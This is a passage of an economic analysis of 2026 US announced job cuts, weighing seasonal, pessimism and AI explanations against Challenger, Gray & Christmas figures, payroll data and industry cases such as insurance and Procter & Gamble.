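| Transportation | 31,243 | 1,444 |
| Technology | 22,291 | 15,616 |
| Health care and health products | 17,107 | 2,798 |
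| All other industries | 37,794 | 38,550 |
| All industries | 108,435 | 58,408 |

Outside transportation, technology and health care, January was an ordinary month for job cuts by 2026 standards. This strongly supports the view that a few large announcements produced the record. It fits the seasonal explanation less well, because a habit of cutting jobs in January should show up in most industries. Employers in the other industries did announce 27% more cuts in January than in December, but that seems to be more because December's total was low than because January's was high.

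UPS's announcement was not followed by another of similar size. Employers attributed 42,042 cuts to Contract Loss through August, 30,784 of them in January. The chemical industry, where Dow accounted for most of January's cuts, announced only 511 more in the next seven months.

Health care job cuts also fell after January, to an average of 2,800. That adds to the suspicion that Challenger mistakenly counted about 14,000 cuts at Trinity Health, because without them the industry's January figure would be about 3,100, close to the later average. This is not proof, since a real plan by some other large employer would have left the same pattern.

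Technology is the exception. Its employers announced another 156,000 cuts after January, seven times as many as in January. Any argument that January began a longer trend has to rest mainly on that industry.

### How much did cuts fall from 2025?

Employers announced 41% fewer cuts from January to November 2026 than in the same months of 2025, when they announced 1,170,821. Much of this decline reflects the end of the federal cuts under DOGE. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *September Job Cuts Fall 37% From August* (2025) attributed 293,753 cuts to DOGE Actions through September. Stocktwits' *Layoff Announcements Cross 1.1 Million Through November* (2025) reported that the firm had recorded no new ones in October or November, so the same figure applies to the first eleven months of 2025.

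| January to November | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All announced cuts | 1,170,821 | 692,510 | −41% |
| Without DOGE Actions | 877,068 | 692,510 | −21% |
| Without DOGE Actions or October | 723,994 | 648,516 | −10% |
| Without DOGE Actions, October or January | 674,199 | 540,081 | −20% |

DOGE Actions account for 61% of the decline. Leaving out the cuts that Challenger attributed to DOGE's downstream effects, such as lost funding at nonprofits, changes the fall only slightly, from 21% to about 19%.

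The last two rows of the table show how much single months affect the result. October 2025 had 153,074 announced cuts, and October 2026 had 43,994. Without October, the fall is 10%. But that comparison is uneven because it removes the biggest month of 2025 and keeps January, the biggest month of 2026. Without January too, the fall returns to 20%. The firm's own figure, which leaves out the whole government sector, was a 15% fall through August.

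By all of these measures, employers outside DOGE's reach planned fewer cuts in 2026 than in 2025. That is hard to reconcile with January as the start of a general retreat. A decline would also be unexpected if AI had added many layoffs to the usual ones, unless cuts for other reasons fell by even more.

### Did the cuts spread?

If pessimism had deepened during the year, cuts should have spread to more industries. Instead, the number of industries with fewer cuts than at the same point in 2025 rose from 18 of 30 in July to 20 in August and 21 in November. Cuts did broaden somewhat at the end. In November alone, 14 industries announced more cuts than a year earlier, including restaurants and hotels, nonprofits, insurers and hospitals.

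The reasons employers gave also count against growing pessimism, at least until the fall. They attributed 105,335 cuts to Market/Economic Conditions through August, and no later month in that period matched January's 28,392. The November figure was 25,107. Even if this category included every September and October cut that employers didn't blame on AI, the total through November would be about 212,500, compared with 245,086 in the same period of 2025, according to Food Logistics' *AI, Tariffs, Market Conditions to Blame for November Job Cuts* (2025). Employers also almost stopped citing tariffs, which they blamed for 37 cuts in the seven months after January.

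Spring was the best test of the pessimism explanation, because the war with Iran then gave employers new reasons to worry and CEO confidence fell sharply. In early March, FXStreet reported a warning that the conflict could lead companies to tighten spending and announce more layoffs.

Announced cuts doubled between February and May, from 48,307 to 97,006. Cuts that employers attributed to AI made up 70% of that increase, and those attributed to economic conditions only 13%, according to CME Group's summary of the May figures. Some employers who were worried about the economy may have cited AI instead. If so, they soon stopped cutting, because July's total was the lowest of the year.

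The pessimism explanation seems to fit the fall better. Market/Economic Conditions was the leading reason for job cuts in September, October and November. Annual inflation also rose from 3.6% in September to 3.8% in October, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), a reprint of an article from The Hill. None of this can have influenced employers making plans in December 2025.

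### Unemployment and payrolls

The unemployment rate was 4.3% in January 2026 and 4.1% in October. It fell to 4.0% in November, when employers cut 6,000 jobs, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Economists had expected a gain of about 90,000. Sellers (2026), in *Payrolls stall in November as insurers cut jobs*, added that the government had revised earlier payroll figures sharply down.

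A loss of 6,000 jobs is well within the survey's margin of error, so the true number could easily have been a modest gain. The loss is also not directly related to the 75,321 cuts in the Challenger report for the same month, although Inland News Today wrote that employers had "shed" those jobs too. Most of the people affected by November's announcements were probably still at work.

Falling unemployment is weaker evidence against the pessimistic forecast than it looks. When immigration is lower, unemployment can edge down even while hiring is poor, and people who have given up looking for work don't count as unemployed. Low unemployment with stalled payrolls looks much like the low-hire, low-fire market of early 2026.

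Hiring plans recovered from January's record low. Employers announced plans to add 678,188 workers through November, 36% more than a year earlier, but about 487,400 of those jobs were seasonal, leaving about 191,000 others. In the August report, Andy Challenger doubted that employers were filling the new positions quickly. The plans don't suggest deep gloom, but they are too small a part of hiring to be a good measure of the labor market.

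Managers expected more cuts as the year ended. EconoTimes' *Survey* (2026) describes a November poll of 1,000 managers at companies with more than 100 employees. Of these managers, 21% said layoffs in the first half of 2027 were definite and 35% said they were probable. They most often linked planned cuts to weaker sales or a downturn (43%), followed by AI or automation (41%). They could choose several reasons, so the two groups overlap to an unknown extent.

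Employers would probably give similarly mixed answers about January 2026 if Challenger's table let them name more than one reason. But the poll can't be used to estimate how many jobs are at risk, because it counts managers, not jobs.

### The growth of AI as a stated reason

The AI explanation fits the spring of 2026 much better than it fits January. AI was the leading stated reason for cuts in every month from March to July, and employers attributed 100,409 cuts to it in those five months. By the end of November, the year's AI-attributed cuts had reached 142,393, up 160% from 54,694 in the same months of 2025. That was two thirds of all the cuts Challenger had ever linked to AI. With DOGE Actions excluded, AI's share of cuts rose from 6% in the first eleven months of 2025 to 21% in the same months of 2026, so DOGE does not explain the increase.

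These cuts also came roughly where one would expect if AI were the cause. Writing software is one of the kinds of work most exposed to AI, and technology companies announced 33,361 cuts in April and 38,242 in May, the two months with the most AI-attributed cuts. Dell, Oracle and Meta were among the companies that announced layoffs in March.

But technology companies also have the largest AI bills, so an industry total can't show whether they are replacing programmers with AI or cutting jobs to pay for data centers. Cuts by occupation would help, but Challenger doesn't publish them. In April, Andy Challenger leaned toward the second explanation. CME Group quoted him as saying that, whether or not AI was replacing individual jobs, it was replacing "the money for those roles".

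Employers then attributed only 8,688 cuts to AI from August to October, fewer than in July alone. Technology cuts were 67% above their 2025 level through July, but only 16% above it by November. If AI were steadily taking over work, layoffs attributed to it would not be expected to fall by 88% between July and October, since the tools had not become worse. Both the monthly AI count and the monthly total depend on when a few large companies make announcements.

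Andy Challenger said of November, for example, that "AI was back in a big way", and he thought the change was that consumer-products makers and insurers were now citing it. Consumer-products companies announced 16,807 cuts that month. Cincinnati-based Procter & Gamble, which had named AI among its reasons for shrinking its product-supply workforce, probably accounts for most of them. Ohio's total rose from 1,380 cuts in November 2025 to 15,790 a year later, and no other Ohio employer stands out in Challenger's account of the month.

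If Challenger put all of Procter & Gamble's cuts under Artificial Intelligence, that one plan could make up well over half of November's AI count. The plan runs until 2030, but Challenger "records the announced figure" when companies announce cuts over several years, according to a note in the August report. So a good part of November's AI count, the highest since May, may be jobs that will still exist in 2027 or 2028, at a company that gave AI as one reason among several. Dow's announcement had much the same effect on January's AI count.

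Without consumer products, November's total would have been about 58,500 announced cuts, almost exactly the monthly average since February. The month's rise is therefore weak evidence about employers in general, whichever reason they gave.

### Insurance as a test case

Insurance is a more promising place to look for AI's effects, since much of the work is handling documents and claims. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts in November, the industry's highest monthly total on record and slightly more than in November 2008. Allstate cited AI as a factor in its reductions. According to Sellers, employment at insurers had also fallen for 13 months in a row, so the decline began around the time companies were planning their January cuts.

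*Insurance job openings surge to 443,000 even as insurers keep cutting staff* (Sellers, 2026) reported that openings in finance and insurance more than doubled in a year while hiring barely changed. An industry that needed fewer people because of AI would not normally advertise so many more jobs. But AI could still explain the cuts if insurers were replacing claims staff with AI specialists who are hard to find, or if the new vacancies were at banks rather than insurers.

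The final revision of the payroll figures could also erase some of the 13 monthly declines, since the preliminary benchmark showed that the figures had missed 85,000 jobs in financial activities, the group that includes insurance.

### Why might AI's share have risen?

The share of job cuts attributed to AI could rise for at least three reasons: AI is replacing more workers, employers are more candid about cuts that AI was already causing, or more employers are AI washing (blaming AI for cuts made for other reasons). Suppose a company cuts 1,000 jobs in each of two years, both times partly because of software and partly because of weak sales. If it calls the first round a restructuring and the second an AI transformation, Challenger's AI count rises by 1,000 even though the reasons for the cuts haven't changed.

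Challenger's own categories contain some evidence of such relabeling. The firm placed 20,219 cuts under "Technological Update (possibly AI)" in 2025, but only 12 from January to August 2026. Either employers became more explicit about AI or the firm began sorting ambiguous announcements differently. Adding that whole category to the 2025 figure reduces the growth in AI cuts from 160% to about 90%, so this relabeling explains only part of the increase.

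Relabeling from other categories is harder to measure. If companies were only renaming cuts, cuts for other reasons should have fallen by about as much as AI cuts rose. Between the first eleven months of 2025 and the same months of 2026, AI cuts rose by about 88,000, while cuts for all other reasons, excluding DOGE Actions, fell by about 272,000. That decline is large enough for relabeling to account for the whole increase in AI cuts. But it is about three times the size of the increase, so something else also reduced the other cuts, and a real increase in AI layoffs during an otherwise calmer year would produce the same numbers.

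If Andy Challenger was right that investors had begun to reward companies for mentioning AI, employers also had a new incentive to cite it when cutting jobs. Whether they were being candid or AI washing, that could raise the count of job cuts attributed to AI without any additional layoffs.

Data on the whole labor market don't depend on what employers choose to say. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labor market analytics firm Lightcast, told Human Resources Director in October that some people were describing AI as replacing workers en masse, but "we are not seeing that in the labor data". *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 中财网, summarized several studies that found no mass unemployment because of AI, but relatively high layoff rates at large companies that had adopted it and greater effects on people early in their careers. The article doesn't name the studies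 or give their numbers, so it is only a rough guide to the research.

"En masse" is a demanding standard. At roughly 1.7 million layoffs and discharges a month, employers would have ended nearly 19 million jobs between January and November, and the 142,393 cuts attributed to AI are less than 1% of that. National figures could look normal even if every announcement was honest and every cut took effect immediately. The lack of a visible effect therefore rules out replacement on a very large scale, but AI could still have replaced tens of thousands of workers.

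If the finding about young workers holds, it is consistent with AI reducing hiring more than it causes layoffs. Most of the weakness in the 2026 labor market was in hiring, which a count of announced job cuts doesn't measure.

### What the later cuts reveal about January

The spring surge makes it more believable that some employers were already thinking about AI when they planned their January cuts. Large companies rarely reorganize on impulse, so a technology company that announced AI layoffs in March had presumably been discussing them for some time. Dow's hope of running its business with fewer people also looks less unusual now that so many other companies have said the same.

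The later announcements don't show that AI caused more of January's cuts than employers said at the time, because they came from different companies in different circumstances. UPS needed fewer sorters because it had decided, a year before the January cuts, to give up half of its Amazon deliveries, and nothing Oracle or Procter & Gamble did afterward changes that. How much AI mattered at Amazon remains as uncertain as before, because only evidence about Amazon's own plans could settle it.

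Applying the AI share from a later month to January's cuts would also give very different answers depending on the month. At November's share, AI would account for about 30,000 of January's 108,435 cuts, four times as many as employers reported. At October's share, it would account for about 3,100.
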